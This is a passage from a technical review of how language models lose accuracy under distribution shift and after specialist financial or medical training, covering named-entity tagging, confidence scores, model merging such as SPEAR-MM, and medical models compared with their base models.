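It has also become harder to say which texts are unfamiliar to a model, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes of models trained on huge collections of text. It gets around this by training a small model from scratch on stories without spelling mistakes and then adding typing errors to the test. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) instead measures how real users' prompts differ from one another. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models generalise less well as the time between training and test text grows, and less well from past to future than from future to past.

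Testers cannot observe every difference between two sources of text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, show that standard corrections account only for those that can be observed. Their method calculates how badly a model could perform if the unobserved differences had a given strength.

### Filings, news and tweets

In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained entity taggers on 1,014 sentences from loan agreements that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They tested the taggers on other sentences from the filings, on financial news and on tweets about general topics.

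| Test source | Sentences | Names | Persons | Organisations | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 299 | 295 | 201 | 56 | 38 |
| Financial news | 300 | 322 | 78 | 151 | 93 |
| General tweets | 300 | 619 | 381 | 135 | 103 |

One tagger is BERT with a new layer that labels each token. The other two are small general models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Zheng and colleagues trained the Qwen models with LoRA to write out a list of names and their types.

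Precision is the share of the names marked by a tagger that are correct, and recall is the share of the names in the text that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the news sentences, BERT had a precision of 39.1% and a recall of 37.6%. It marked about 310 stretches of text as names and correctly found about 121 of the 322 names. Its F1 is 2 × 39.1 × 37.6 ÷ 76.7, or 38.3. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 stays close to the lower one, so a precision of 90% and a recall of 10% give an F1 of 18. A name marked with the wrong boundaries or type counts as two errors, a false name and a missed one.

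The table gives F1 on each source. The first two rows are averages over three training runs, and the last is a single run.

| Model | Filings | Financial news | General tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.4 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2 | 52.1 | 47.7 |

BERT loses about two thirds of its score between filings and tweets. The smaller Qwen model's score falls by 11 points on tweets and by 15 on news, where the fall is mostly due to recall dropping from 34.7% to 18.0%. The larger Qwen model's score does not fall on either source and is highest on news. Its differences of 2 to 6 points mean little with a single run and about 300 sentences per source, but a fall as large as BERT's would have been obvious. Training on filings therefore does not always cause a large gap between sources.

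Comparisons between BERT and the Qwen models are only approximate. Zheng and colleagues checked the position of each name that BERT marked, but for the Qwen models they compared lists of names without positions.

### How much of the fall comes from the change of source

Lu and Huo (2025), in *Financial Named Entity Recognition*, provide a rough control for financial news. They trained BERT on FiNER-ORD, the collection from which Zheng and colleagues took their news sentences. The model reached an F1 of 87.4, averaged over the three types of name, which is 49 points higher than BERT trained on filings. The exact difference is uncertain because the two studies scored differently and tested different sentences. Still, BERT can clearly learn to tag this news well, so the difficulty of the news cannot explain a drop from 70.3 to 38.3.

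Some of the drop probably comes from an odd labelling rule in the filings. Salinas Alvarado, Verspoor and Baldwin (2015), in *Domain Adaption of Named Entity Recognition to Support Credit Risk Assessment*, built this corpus from eight loan agreements and automatically labelled every "lender" and "borrower" as a person. Persons make up 68% of the names in the filings test, presumably largely because of this rule. In a news article, "lender" is an ordinary word for a bank, so a tagger that applies the filings rule there makes a concept-shift error.

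Salinas Alvarado and colleagues also tested the reverse, training a tagger on general news and testing it on loan agreements. They used an older kind of tagger, which works from features such as capital letters and word endings. It scored 82.9 on news but 17.2 on three of the loan agreements. As a control, of the kind Koh and colleagues later recommended, they trained the same type of tagger on the other five agreements, and it scored 82.7 on the same three. The agreements were therefore no harder than the news for a tagger trained on the right source. The 65-point loss again includes the effect of the labelling rule, which a tagger trained on news could not have learned. The news-trained tagger also made errors unrelated to that rule, such as labelling the capitalised contract terms "Credit Extensions" and "Repayment Period" as organisations.

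Zheng and colleagues did not train a tagger on tweets, so there is no such control for the tweet results. BERT's 46-point fall could be due to informal writing, the move away from finance, different annotation or the difficulty of the tweets themselves. The tweets also contain about twice as many names per sentence as the filings. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are mixed together, and describe the tweets as an extreme test rather than a sample of financial social media.

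They also dropped 2,179 of the 2,807 tweets in the original test set, which contained names of types other than person, organisation and location, and then sampled 300 of the remaining 628. This filter does not seem to have caused the low scores. When they kept all the tweets and ignored the names of other types, BERT's F1 was 19.5, compared with 24.1 with the filter. In one run of the smaller Qwen model, it was 29.1, compared with 29.7.

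These results are all cross-source gaps. They do not measure forgetting, because Zheng and colleagues did not test the models before training them on filings. BERT had no layer for labelling names at that point, but the Qwen models could have attempted the task from instructions alone. A larger model could score high even without training for the task, as Llama 3.1 8B did in Lu and Huo's tests, with 78.4 on the financial news. Testing the Qwen models this way before and after training would show whether training on filings had made them worse at tagging news.

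### Confidence scores on other sources

A company could accept a tagger's high-confidence answers and send the rest to a person. This works only if the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones on the text the company receives. Zheng and colleagues compared five such scores for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which writes its answers in JSON, a format with brackets, quotation marks and field names.

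The table shows how well each confidence score ranks the names the model extracts, measured by AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct name scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence score | Calculation | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output | Geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
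| Average token | Ordinary mean of the same probabilities | 0.823 | 0.666 | 0.605 |
| Name only | Geometric mean over the tokens of the name | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Type only | Geometric mean over the tokens of the type label | 0.492 | 0.536 | 0.511 |
| Agreement | Share of five random answers that contain the same name and type | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

The whole-output score is the best on filings, but the name-only score is better than it on news and tweets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the JSON format causes this. Once the model has learned the format, it gives brackets and field names a probability near 1, whatever the source of the text. If an answer has 17 such tokens and 3 name tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the name-only score is 0.5, but the whole-output score is 0.5 to the power of 3/20, or about 0.90. On tweets, the average whole-output score was above 0.9 even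 for wrong names.

This explanation is incomplete, because the format takes up just as much of the answer on filings, where the whole-output score works best. The number of names per sentence may also contribute. The whole-output score is the same for every name in a sentence, so it cannot distinguish a correct name from a wrong one next to it. This matters more in tweets, which contain more names. The results fit this account, since the name-only score leads by 0.095 on tweets but by only 0.029 on news, and the lead on news is about the size of the variation between runs.

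It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. In the single run of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the name-only score was higher than the whole-output score on filings, at 0.819 against 0.764. It fell more outside filings, and the two were nearly equal on tweets, at 0.638 and 0.637. BERT's confidence, the average probability of its chosen labels, had an AUROC of 0.922 on filings but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. The only result common to all three models is that probability-based scores that work well on filings are much less reliable elsewhere.

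A confidence score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a probability. If a score is well calibrated, 80% of the names with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. For the smaller Qwen model, the name-only score was off by 0.36 to 0.41 on average, mostly because it was too high, while the agreement score was off by only 0.10 to 0.12. But on news and tweets, the agreement score failed at the top of its range, where a user would trust it most. The model often wrongly labelled prominent capitalised words as persons or organisations in all five answers, so repeating the question did not expose the error. The 2015 tagger had made a similar mistake with "Credit Extensions".

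### What abstention gains

Abstention means withholding the answers with the lowest confidence. Zheng and colleagues counted a sentence as wrong if the model's answer contained any error. They ranked sentences by confidence, using the lowest name-only score in each. On the filings, Qwen2.5-0.5B made an error in 34.3% of sentences. Among the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence, the error rate was below 2% in every run.

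That result looks surprisingly good for a model with an F1 of 37.4, probably because many sentences in the filings contain no names, and an empty answer to such a sentence counts as correct. Zheng and colleagues scored empty answers with the whole-output score, which tends to be high because nearly every token in an empty answer is part of the output format. The most trusted 40% may therefore be mostly sentences with nothing to extract.

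The results for individual names are much more modest. Keeping the 60% of extracted names with the highest name-only score raised precision on filings from 40.5% to 56.4%, so more than four in ten of the names kept were still wrong. Keeping half of BERT's names raised its precision on filings far more, from 66.7% to 98.7%.

On news, Qwen2.5-0.5B made errors in 58.8% of sentences. Abstention reduced this to 15–25%, but only by withholding most of the answers. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence score could be used to identify a useful group of correct ones. This is partly because the average tweet contains two names and the model's recall was 24%. If it found each name independently, it would find both only about 6% of the time.

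Abstention helped about as much on tweets as on news when results were counted by individual names. Keeping only the most confident 60% raised precision from 30.8% to 42.7% on tweets and from 30.7% to 40.8% on news. Neither precision is high enough for use without a human check. Zheng and colleagues recommend first detecting text that is very different from the training data and sending it to a person, then using confidence scores on the rest. They did not build or test such a detector.

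### General models on financial text

General models can also lose accuracy on financial text. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) built *FinNLI*, a financial version of the inference task in MultiNLI. They took sentences from annual reports, filings and earnings calls, and used GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B to write a second sentence for each. Finance experts labelled the 3,304 test pairs. A BART-Large model trained on MultiNLI scored 89.9% on that dataset but 70.9% on FinNLI. A version of DeBERTa with similar training fell from 91.1% to 68.3%.

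Magomere and colleagues attribute these falls to the change of domain, but their choice of test pairs makes the falls larger. To include difficult cases, they selected some pairs on which another general inference model disagreed with the label that GPT-4 or Llama had intended. The experts changed 47% of the intended labels in these pairs, compared with 14% where the model had agreed. This selection favours pairs that are hard for general models or ambiguous to anyone.

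Training on financial pairs recovered little of the loss, raising BART-Large's F1 on the same test from 72.1 to 74.2, averaged over the three labels. The best of the other models trained on the pairs reached 74.6. By Koh and colleagues' reasoning, most of the 19-point fall therefore reflects the difficulty of the test rather than unfamiliarity with finance. The control is imperfect because Llama produced the training labels and experts did not correct them. The experts agreed with 77% of the labels in a sample of 626 pairs written with the same prompt, so better training data might have recovered more.

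Scores depended more on which model wrote the second sentence in each pair than on financial training. Without that training, BART-Large scored 80.4 on the pairs written by Llama and 65.2 on those written by GPT-4, although both sets came from the same kinds of financial document.

FinNLI also includes a comparison closer to a test of forgetting, between FinMA 7B, a model trained on financial instructions, and Llama-2-7B-chat, which Magomere and colleagues name as its base model. FinMA 7B scored 23.2 and Llama-2-7B-chat scored 34.9. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33, so neither model showed much ability at the task. When asked to explain their reasoning, FinMA 7B and its larger version gave no meaningful responses, whereas the Llama model's score rose by about 6 points. The financial training may have damaged FinMA's ability to follow unfamiliar instructions, but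 the scores are too low to show a loss of reasoning about finance.

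## A bank's language model trained on 500 billion tokens of internal documents

In *SPEAR-MM* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Capital One, a US bank, measured forgetting in finance more directly by testing one model before and after specialist training. They started with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a general model with 8 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on 500 billion tokens of internal business documents. The specialised model retained an average of 69.7% of the base model's score across seven general benchmarks. Moving some of its weights partway back to their original values raised this to as much as 91.2%.

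The exact amount of training is uncertain. Training on 500 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report using 256 A100 processors for about three days. In that time, the processors could perform at most about 2.1 × 10²² operations, and real training runs are much slower than the maximum rated speed. Either the run took longer than reported or the model was trained on fewer tokens. It was still probably trained on hundreds of times more tokens than the Llama 3 models in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025), whose general performance remained stable after up to 400 million tokens of company filings.

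### Which general abilities fell

The table shows retention on each benchmark, first after continued pretraining alone and then after further supervised fine-tuning on 250,000 instruction pairs.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Continued pretraining (%) | With fine-tuning added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge in 57 subjects | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice school science | 91.5 | 99.5 |
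| GPQA | Multiple-choice graduate-level science | 84.2 | 91.8 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder MMLU with more answer options | 63.8 | 78.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 53.1 | 72.2 |
| MATH-HARD | Difficult competition mathematics | 33.8 | 50.3 |
| Average | | 69.7 | 82.0 |

Only the GSM8K result is close to the average of 69.7%. The model would lose less than a tenth of its original accuracy on MMLU-style questions and two thirds on hard mathematics. The average also depends on which benchmarks the testers include. Without MATH-HARD, it would be 75.7%.

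Guessing makes the multiple-choice losses look smaller than they are. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. If the base model had scored 30%, a specialised model that guessed every answer would still retain 83% of that score, almost the same as the 84.2% in the table. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues give no raw scores, so the GPQA result could reflect a small loss of ability or a nearly complete one. Guessing helps much less on GSM8K, MATH-HARD and IFEval, where the model has to write its own answer.

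Part of the loss is probably in how the model responds to requests. The added fine-tuning raised retention by 19 points on both GSM8K and IFEval, but by less than 1 point on MMLU. The instruction pairs may have restored the model's tendency to work through a problem and answer in the expected form, although they could also have contained some arithmetic.

It is also unclear which version of LLaMA-3.1-8B the researchers used as the base model, because Meta released it both with and without instruction training. The 100% baseline is probably the instruction-trained version's score, since training the other version on 250,000 instruction pairs should have raised its IFEval score instead of lowering it to 72.2% of the baseline. If the specialist training started from the version without instruction training, some of the apparent forgetting is the absence of Meta's instruction training.

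### Better answers to factual questions, worse summaries

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also tested the model on three internal financial tasks: about 1,000 factual questions (CloseQA), about 1,000 reasoning questions (OpenQA) and about 600 documents to summarise. Continued pretraining improved the result by 64.9 on factual questions but by only 0.7 on reasoning questions. It lowered the result on summaries by 90.3 with no example in the prompt and by 29.4 with one.

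The paper labels these figures as percentage points, but they are probably percentages of the base model's score. The summary score is an average of ROUGE measures, which count the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. It could fall by 90.3 points only if the base model had matched the human summaries almost word for word. One of the paper's charts also plots in-domain performance relative to the base model, and the 27.5% it shows for one merged model equals the average of that model's four "point" gains. On this reading, a gain of 64.9 could mean that the share of factual questions answered correctly rose from 40% to 66%, and the zero-shot summary score fell to about a tenth of the base model's.

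Continued pretraining made the model 13.5% worse at the bank's own tasks, by the same four-way average. Factual questions about internal documents mostly require facts that the base model had never seen, so continued pretraining helps with them. To summarise a document, the model must also follow the request, select the main points and stop at a suitable length. Continued pretraining instead trains it to continue a document in the same style. Performance fell less when the prompt included one example, which suggests that the model could still summarise to some extent but often failed to respond properly to an instruction alone. Its low retention on IFEval also suggests this.

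### How merging works

Model merging combines the weights of two models without training them again. In its simplest form, it moves every weight along a straight line between the base model's value, θ₀, and the specialised model's value, θₛ:

merged weight = θ₀ + λ(θₛ − θ₀)

At λ = 0 the result is the base model, at λ = 1 it is the specialised model, and at λ = 0.5 every weight is halfway between its values in the two models.

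An idealised calculation shows why the halfway model can have more than half of the benefit and less than half of the damage. Suppose that error on general text rises with the square of the distance from the base model, and error on financial text rises with the square of the distance from the specialised model. A merged model that is a fraction λ of the way from the base model to the specialised model then has λ² of the specialised model's increase in error on general text and 1 − (1 − λ)² of its reduction in error on financial text. At λ = 0.5, these shares are 25% and 75%. Real errors follow such curves only roughly, and the approximation can fail when training has moved the weights a long way.

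In *BidirLM* (2026), which adapted general language models into text encoders, performance peaked when the adapted and original weights were merged in roughly equal proportions. Evidence from finance also gives merging qualified support. In *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) merged Llama-3-8B with a public version that other researchers had further pretrained on finance. They tested nine values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, on 18 financial tasks. The best merge had a higher average score than the average obtained by taking the better parent model's score on each task, but they appear to have chosen λ using these same tasks. They interpret the improvement as a recovery of general knowledge, though they did not test the models outside finance.

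Merging can also combine specialist knowledge with instruction training. *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data* (2024) merged a model further pretrained on Japanese financial text with a general instruction-tuned model, assuming that the two kinds of training change the weights independently. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) used merging to preserve a much larger model's ability to follow instructions after further pretraining on 20 billion tokens of US regulatory filings. Researchers have also tried merging with legal models.

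### How SPEAR-MM selects the weights to restore

SPEAR-MM is a selective form of merging. It first compares each weight matrix in the specialised model, Wₛ, with the same matrix in the base model, W₀, and computes two scores:

change score = (‖Wₛ − W₀‖ ÷ ‖W₀‖) × SNR

structure score = Σ[σᵢ(W₀) − σᵢ(Wₛ)] ÷ Σσᵢ(W₀)

The size of a matrix, ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the first part of the change score is the relative change. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, estimates how much of the matrix is structure rather than random noise. The singular values σᵢ measure how strongly a matrix amplifies its input in its main directions. A structure score of 0.1 means this amplification has fallen by 10%.

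The method ranks each matrix against others of the same type by a weighted sum of the two scores. Attention matrices control how the model combines information from different tokens, while MLP matrices process each token separately. The method then moves a chosen fraction of the highest-ranked matrices back towards the base model using spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line and so preserves the size of the weights. The choice between arc and line makes little difference when two matrices are very similar. In *BidirLM*, the adapted Qwen model had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to its base. For two matrices of equal size with that similarity, the straight-line midpoint is less than 1% smaller than either.

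Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested three settings, named for how much they restore.

| Model | MLP / attention restored | Average retention (%) | Factual questions | Reasoning questions | Summaries, no example | Summaries, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | None | 69.7 | +64.9 | +0.7 | −90.3 | −29.4 |
| Conservative | 40% / 40% | 86.8 | +54.6 | +0.8 | +40.1 | +14.6 |
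| Balanced | 50% / 60% | 88.7 | +53.3 | +0.5 | +34.8 | +15.2 |
| Aggressive | 60% / 95% | 91.2 | +51.9 | +0.1 | +29.4 | +16.8 |

All three settings lose some of the gain on factual questions, but produce better summaries than either the base model or the fully specialised one. The Aggressive setting raises the share of the original score retained to 97.5% on GSM8K and 92.2% on IFEval, but only to 67.0% on MATH-HARD.

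The reason for restoring these particular matrices is unclear. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues write that large, reliable changes probably encode financial knowledge, yet their algorithm undoes the changes in the highest-scoring matrices. Li and colleagues' finding that the most-changed layers were often not the most important ones casts further doubt on the choice. In a comparison of selection rules, the combined score gave 88.7% retention and SNR alone gave 87.2%. SNR describes the matrix itself rather than how much training changed it, so measuring the changes seems to have added little.

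### Problems with the reported results

According to the abstract, SPEAR-MM retains 91.2% of general capabilities while keeping 94% of the gains from specialisation. No single setting in the published tables achieves both. The Aggressive setting retains the 91.2%, but keeps only 80% of the gain that continued pretraining made on factual questions (51.9 ÷ 64.9). Only the Conservative setting matches the 94%, and only when compared with the smaller gain of a fine-tuned model (54.6 ÷ 57.8). Compared with continued pretraining, it keeps 84%. The claimed saving in computation also differs between the abstract (90%), the conclusion (60%) and the main text (over 99%).

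The retention figures are probably not held-out scores. The last step of the published algorithm evaluates candidate merges and chooses the one that best balances internal tasks and external benchmarks. These external benchmarks appear to be the same ones used for the final results, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for making the choice. Choosing the highest-scoring of several similar merges might add a point or two to the average by chance. That is too little to explain a rise from 69.7% to 91.2%, but it could explain why the Conservative setting (86.8%) beat a model trained with eight layers frozen (86.1%).

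It is also unclear how much of the recovery comes from merging. If the researchers merged the model that had received the extra fine-tuning, the gain should be measured from that model's 82.0%, and the Aggressive setting added 9 points instead of 21.5. The improvement in summaries is compatible with this, since the fine-tuned model also beat the base model on summaries.

The experiment does not compare SPEAR-MM with a plain merge of all the weights, which would show whether the selection is worth the added effort. The Aggressive setting keeps 80% of the gain on factual questions and 29% of the general loss, close to the 75% and 25% that the idealised calculation gives for an ordinary halfway merge. The agreement may be a coincidence, but it means the results give little reason to prefer SPEAR-MM to the simpler method.

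Other methods also did fairly well. Continued pretraining with LoRA at rank 8 retained 85.6%, but the tables give no in-domain results for LoRA or the frozen-layer models, so it is hard to tell how much specialist knowledge they gained. All the results come from one base model, and the training documents and financial tests are private. Other researchers could test the method on public data, but they cannot check the bank's own gains.

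### Mixing general text into the training

Developers can also try to prevent the loss by training on general and financial text together. Bloomberg, a financial data company, did this with BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, trained the model from scratch on 569 billion tokens from a collection that was 51% financial documents and 49% general text.

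BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public financial tasks, compared with 53.0 for OPT-66B, a general model of similar size. It also did better on general tests, scoring 39.2% on MMLU against 36.0% for OPT-66B. Wu and colleagues concluded that specialising in finance had not weakened the model's general abilities. But BloombergGPT has no base model to compare it with, so forgetting can't be measured, and the comparison with OPT-66B was uneven because OPT-66B was trained with only 69% as much computation. A better control would be a copy of BloombergGPT trained on the same amount of text, all of it general. That copy might have scored higher than 39.2% on MMLU, and the difference would be the accuracy lost by specialising.

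*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that developers specialising an existing model can rarely add a sample of its original training data, the obvious choice of general text, because most model developers keep some or all of that data private. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues reject the approach because it would require storing sensitive data. This is a weak objection to using public general text, and they did not test mixing it in.

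In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned general instruction-tuned models on a substitute mixture of 2 million samples. Of these, 54% were financial, 20% were translations, 16% were general text, 8% were questions with supporting documents, and 2.2% covered reasoning, mathematics and code. The table shows results for the three largest models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after | HumanEval, before → after |
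|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.78 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.88 → 0.50 |
| Llama 70B | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.78 → 0.80 |

Caillaut and colleagues describe the models as generally on par with their base models, which is accurate for general knowledge (TriviaQA). The large exception is the Qwen model on HumanEval, where it solved about 62 fewer of the 164 programming problems after specialisation. The researchers had expected some loss because they had not focused on code. But the small share of code in the mixture cannot be the whole explanation, since the Llama model improved slightly after training on the same data. A change in how the Qwen model presents its answers may have contributed. Before specialisation, it scored 0.88 when the prompt used its normal chat format and 0.37 without it.

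Another precaution is to keep the learning rate low. Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad (2023), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models*, did this when they trained Pythia, a family of general models, on 24 billion tokens of financial news and filings. The MMLU score of the version with 1 billion weights went from 26.3% to 26.1%, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the same model started well above chance and fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Training on a tenth of the financial text lowered the HellaSwag score less, to 45.3%. Selecting that tenth for its similarity to the financial test tasks also gave better results on those tasks, on average, than training on all the text.

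### Damage from training on narrow financial tasks

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can reduce a model's accuracy outside its domain more than continued pretraining on billions of tokens. In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a general model with about 4 billion weights, on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company reports. Accuracy on the FinQA test rose from 23.8% to 55.8%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.2% to 25.3%. Although the specialised model retained 47% of its original MMLU score, it did no better than guessing.

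Fine-tuning does not usually cause such a collapse. The same base model lost 5.0 points on MMLU after training on GSM8K and 2.3 points after training on medical questions. The answer format may partly explain the collapse, because the MMLU test requires step-by-step reasoning ending in a letter, whereas FinQA answers are mostly numbers. Ki and colleagues do not analyse the wrong answers, so the score does not show whether the model lost the knowledge or stopped using it.

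Their own remedy is to keep both models and switch between them. Before each token, a small network called a router reads the base model's internal state and estimates whether the specialised model is needed. In clear cases one model chooses the token, and in doubtful ones the system blends the two models' probabilities. Compared with using the FinQA model alone, routing raised MMLU accuracy to 46.9% but lowered FinQA accuracy to 45.9%. It kept about two thirds of the financial gain, and general accuracy was still 7 points below the base model's. In a test with a mathematics model, routing took 1.4 times as long as running the specialised model alone and used twice the memory. Storing the specialised weights as a LoRA adapter removed most of the extra memory.

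Fine-tuning can even reduce accuracy within finance. In *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned general models on financial questions with worked reasoning, many of them based on textbooks for professional exams. They tested the models on 778 questions from such exams, trading problems and FinQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

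| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Equal merge with the base | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.2 | 72.0 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 77.5 | 73.5 | Not tested | 79.2 |

Self-distillation changes the training objective so that the model stays closer to its starting point. A frozen copy of the base model computes probabilities for each training example, and the objective gives a weight of 0.8 to matching those probabilities and 0.2 to reproducing the example. The method needs no general text, unlike mixing, and it limits the model's change during training rather than reversing it later, as merging does.

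Hayrapetyan and colleagues interpret the lower scores after ordinary fine-tuning as a loss of existing financial skills. They report only total scores, so it is unclear which skills suffered. Other language models generated the worked reasoning in the training data, and imitating their style may have hurt performance without removing any financial knowledge. The size of the drop for Qwen3.5-4B is also uncertain, because the text gives a score of 73.1 for the fine-tuned model used in the merge, while the table gives 72.0.

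The evidence that fine-tuning harmed the model is stronger than the evidence that merging made it better than the base model. If 100 of the 778 answers changed between two versions of a model, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points. Falls of 3.2 and 4.0 points in two separate models would then be hard to attribute to chance. The merged model's lead of 0.9 points over the base model is only seven questions, which could easily be due to chance.

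## Medical and financial models compared with general models

A loss of general accuracy may be worth it if specialisation makes a model much better in its own domain. But the gain can be small. On financial sentiment, the general model Qwen 2.5 did as well as the financial model FinBERT-Tone. Measuring the gain, like measuring forgetting, requires comparing the specialised model with its own base model, but on tests from its domain.

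### Medical models against their base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compares seven medical language models from 2023 and 2024 with general models. Developers built the medical models from versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, mostly by training them further on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The tests were 13 sets of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, research abstracts and the medical subjects in MMLU.

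In the main comparison, each prompt contained three solved examples (three-shot prompting). Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, so Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt separately for each model on each test. They tried up to 110 prompts, combining 11 layouts with 10 sets of examples, and kept the one that gave the most correct answers on separate validation questions.

They allowed for sampling error with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test questions at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the difference between the two models' scores. After 10,000 repetitions, the medical model wins if the middle 95% of the differences are all above zero, loses if they are all below zero, and ties otherwise.

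The seven medical models won 11 of the 89 comparisons, tied 44 and lost 34. Averaged across the models, the rates were 12.1% wins, 49.8% ties and 38.2% losses. Only OpenBioLLM-70B and BioMistral-7B won more often than they lost. Meditron-7B lost on 10 of the 13 tests and BioMedGPT-LM-7B on 12.

A tie here means that the test could not detect a difference. Nine of the 13 tests are MMLU subjects with only 100 to 310 questions each. On a 100-question test where two models differed on a fifth of their answers, the medical model would need a lead of about 9 points to win. If medical training had made no difference, chance would still have produced about two wins and two losses in the 89 comparisons.

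### How each control changes the verdict

The developers of these models typically reported that medical training improved performance. In an extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) examined how nine such papers had reached their conclusions. Three did not compare the medical model with its base model. None fully accounted for the effect of the prompt, and none tested whether the improvements were statistically significant.

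To see how much this mattered, the researchers removed two of their controls. They chose the prompt that suited the medical model, gave the same prompt to the base model, and counted any higher score as a win, however small the difference. With no examples in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins on the knowledge tests rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

Choosing the best prompt for each model and testing differences for statistical significance can each change the result of a comparison. When Clinical-Camel-70B and its base model both used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel won 54.5% of the three-shot comparisons and lost none. When each model used its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel won none and lost 36.4%. On one of the tests, the two best prompts differed mainly in their headings. One put the word "Question" between asterisks and followed it with an equals sign, while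 the other used hash signs and a colon. The significance test mattered more for LLaVA-Med-7B, which answers questions about medical images. It scored higher than its base model on five of eight tests, but only one of those leads was significant.

The results also depend on how a model gives its answer. For the main results, the models answered in free text, and an answer was marked wrong if it matched no option or more than one. Jeong and colleagues also ran the tests with the models allowed to answer only with an option's letter. The table shows the medical models' results under both methods, and after further fine-tuning of both models in each pair.

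| Tests | Condition | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Three examples, free text | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples, letters only | 11.2 | 74.2 | 14.6 |
| Medical knowledge | Fine-tuned on each test's training set | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes | Three examples, free text | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes | Three examples, letters only | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
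| Clinical notes | Fine-tuned on each test's training set | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

On medical knowledge, restricting the answers to letters removed more than half of the medical models' losses to general models. Many of the medical models had apparently retained the knowledge but become worse at giving a usable answer. Their share of wins did not rise, however, so the restriction revealed no advantage over the general models.

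### Clinical notes and further fine-tuning

Doctors' notes contain jargon, abbreviations and grammatical errors that are rare in research articles. The extended study therefore tested ten medical models on questions about real notes, a different source of text within the same domain. The prompt had room for three examples with only three of the eight datasets. In one of these three, models had to decide whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note, and in the other two they had to identify what an abbreviation stands for.

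The medical models won 8 of these 30 comparisons, tied 5 and lost 17, and the losses are cases of forgetting within medicine. There were fewer ties than in the medical knowledge comparisons, probably because the tests here have between 1,422 and 3,458 questions and can detect smaller differences.

Two models did much better when the prompt contained no examples. Clinical-Camel-70B won on seven of the eight datasets and Med42-v1-70B on six. Both came from a version of Llama 2 without instruction training, and their medical training included conversations, which could have taught them to answer questions at all. Clinical-Camel's results support this explanation, because it must have won on at least two of the three smaller-prompt datasets without examples but won on none of them with three examples.

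The study's best evidence for medical pretraining comes from the fine-tuned models. After both models in each pair were fine-tuned with LoRA on a test's own training set, the medical models won 14 of 26 comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none. The average gain was only 1.6 percentage points, and nearly all the comparisons on clinical notes were ties. The gains may be small partly because the base models had already trained on much of the same material, since open training datasets often include PubMed articles.

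### Evidence that medical fine-tuning helps

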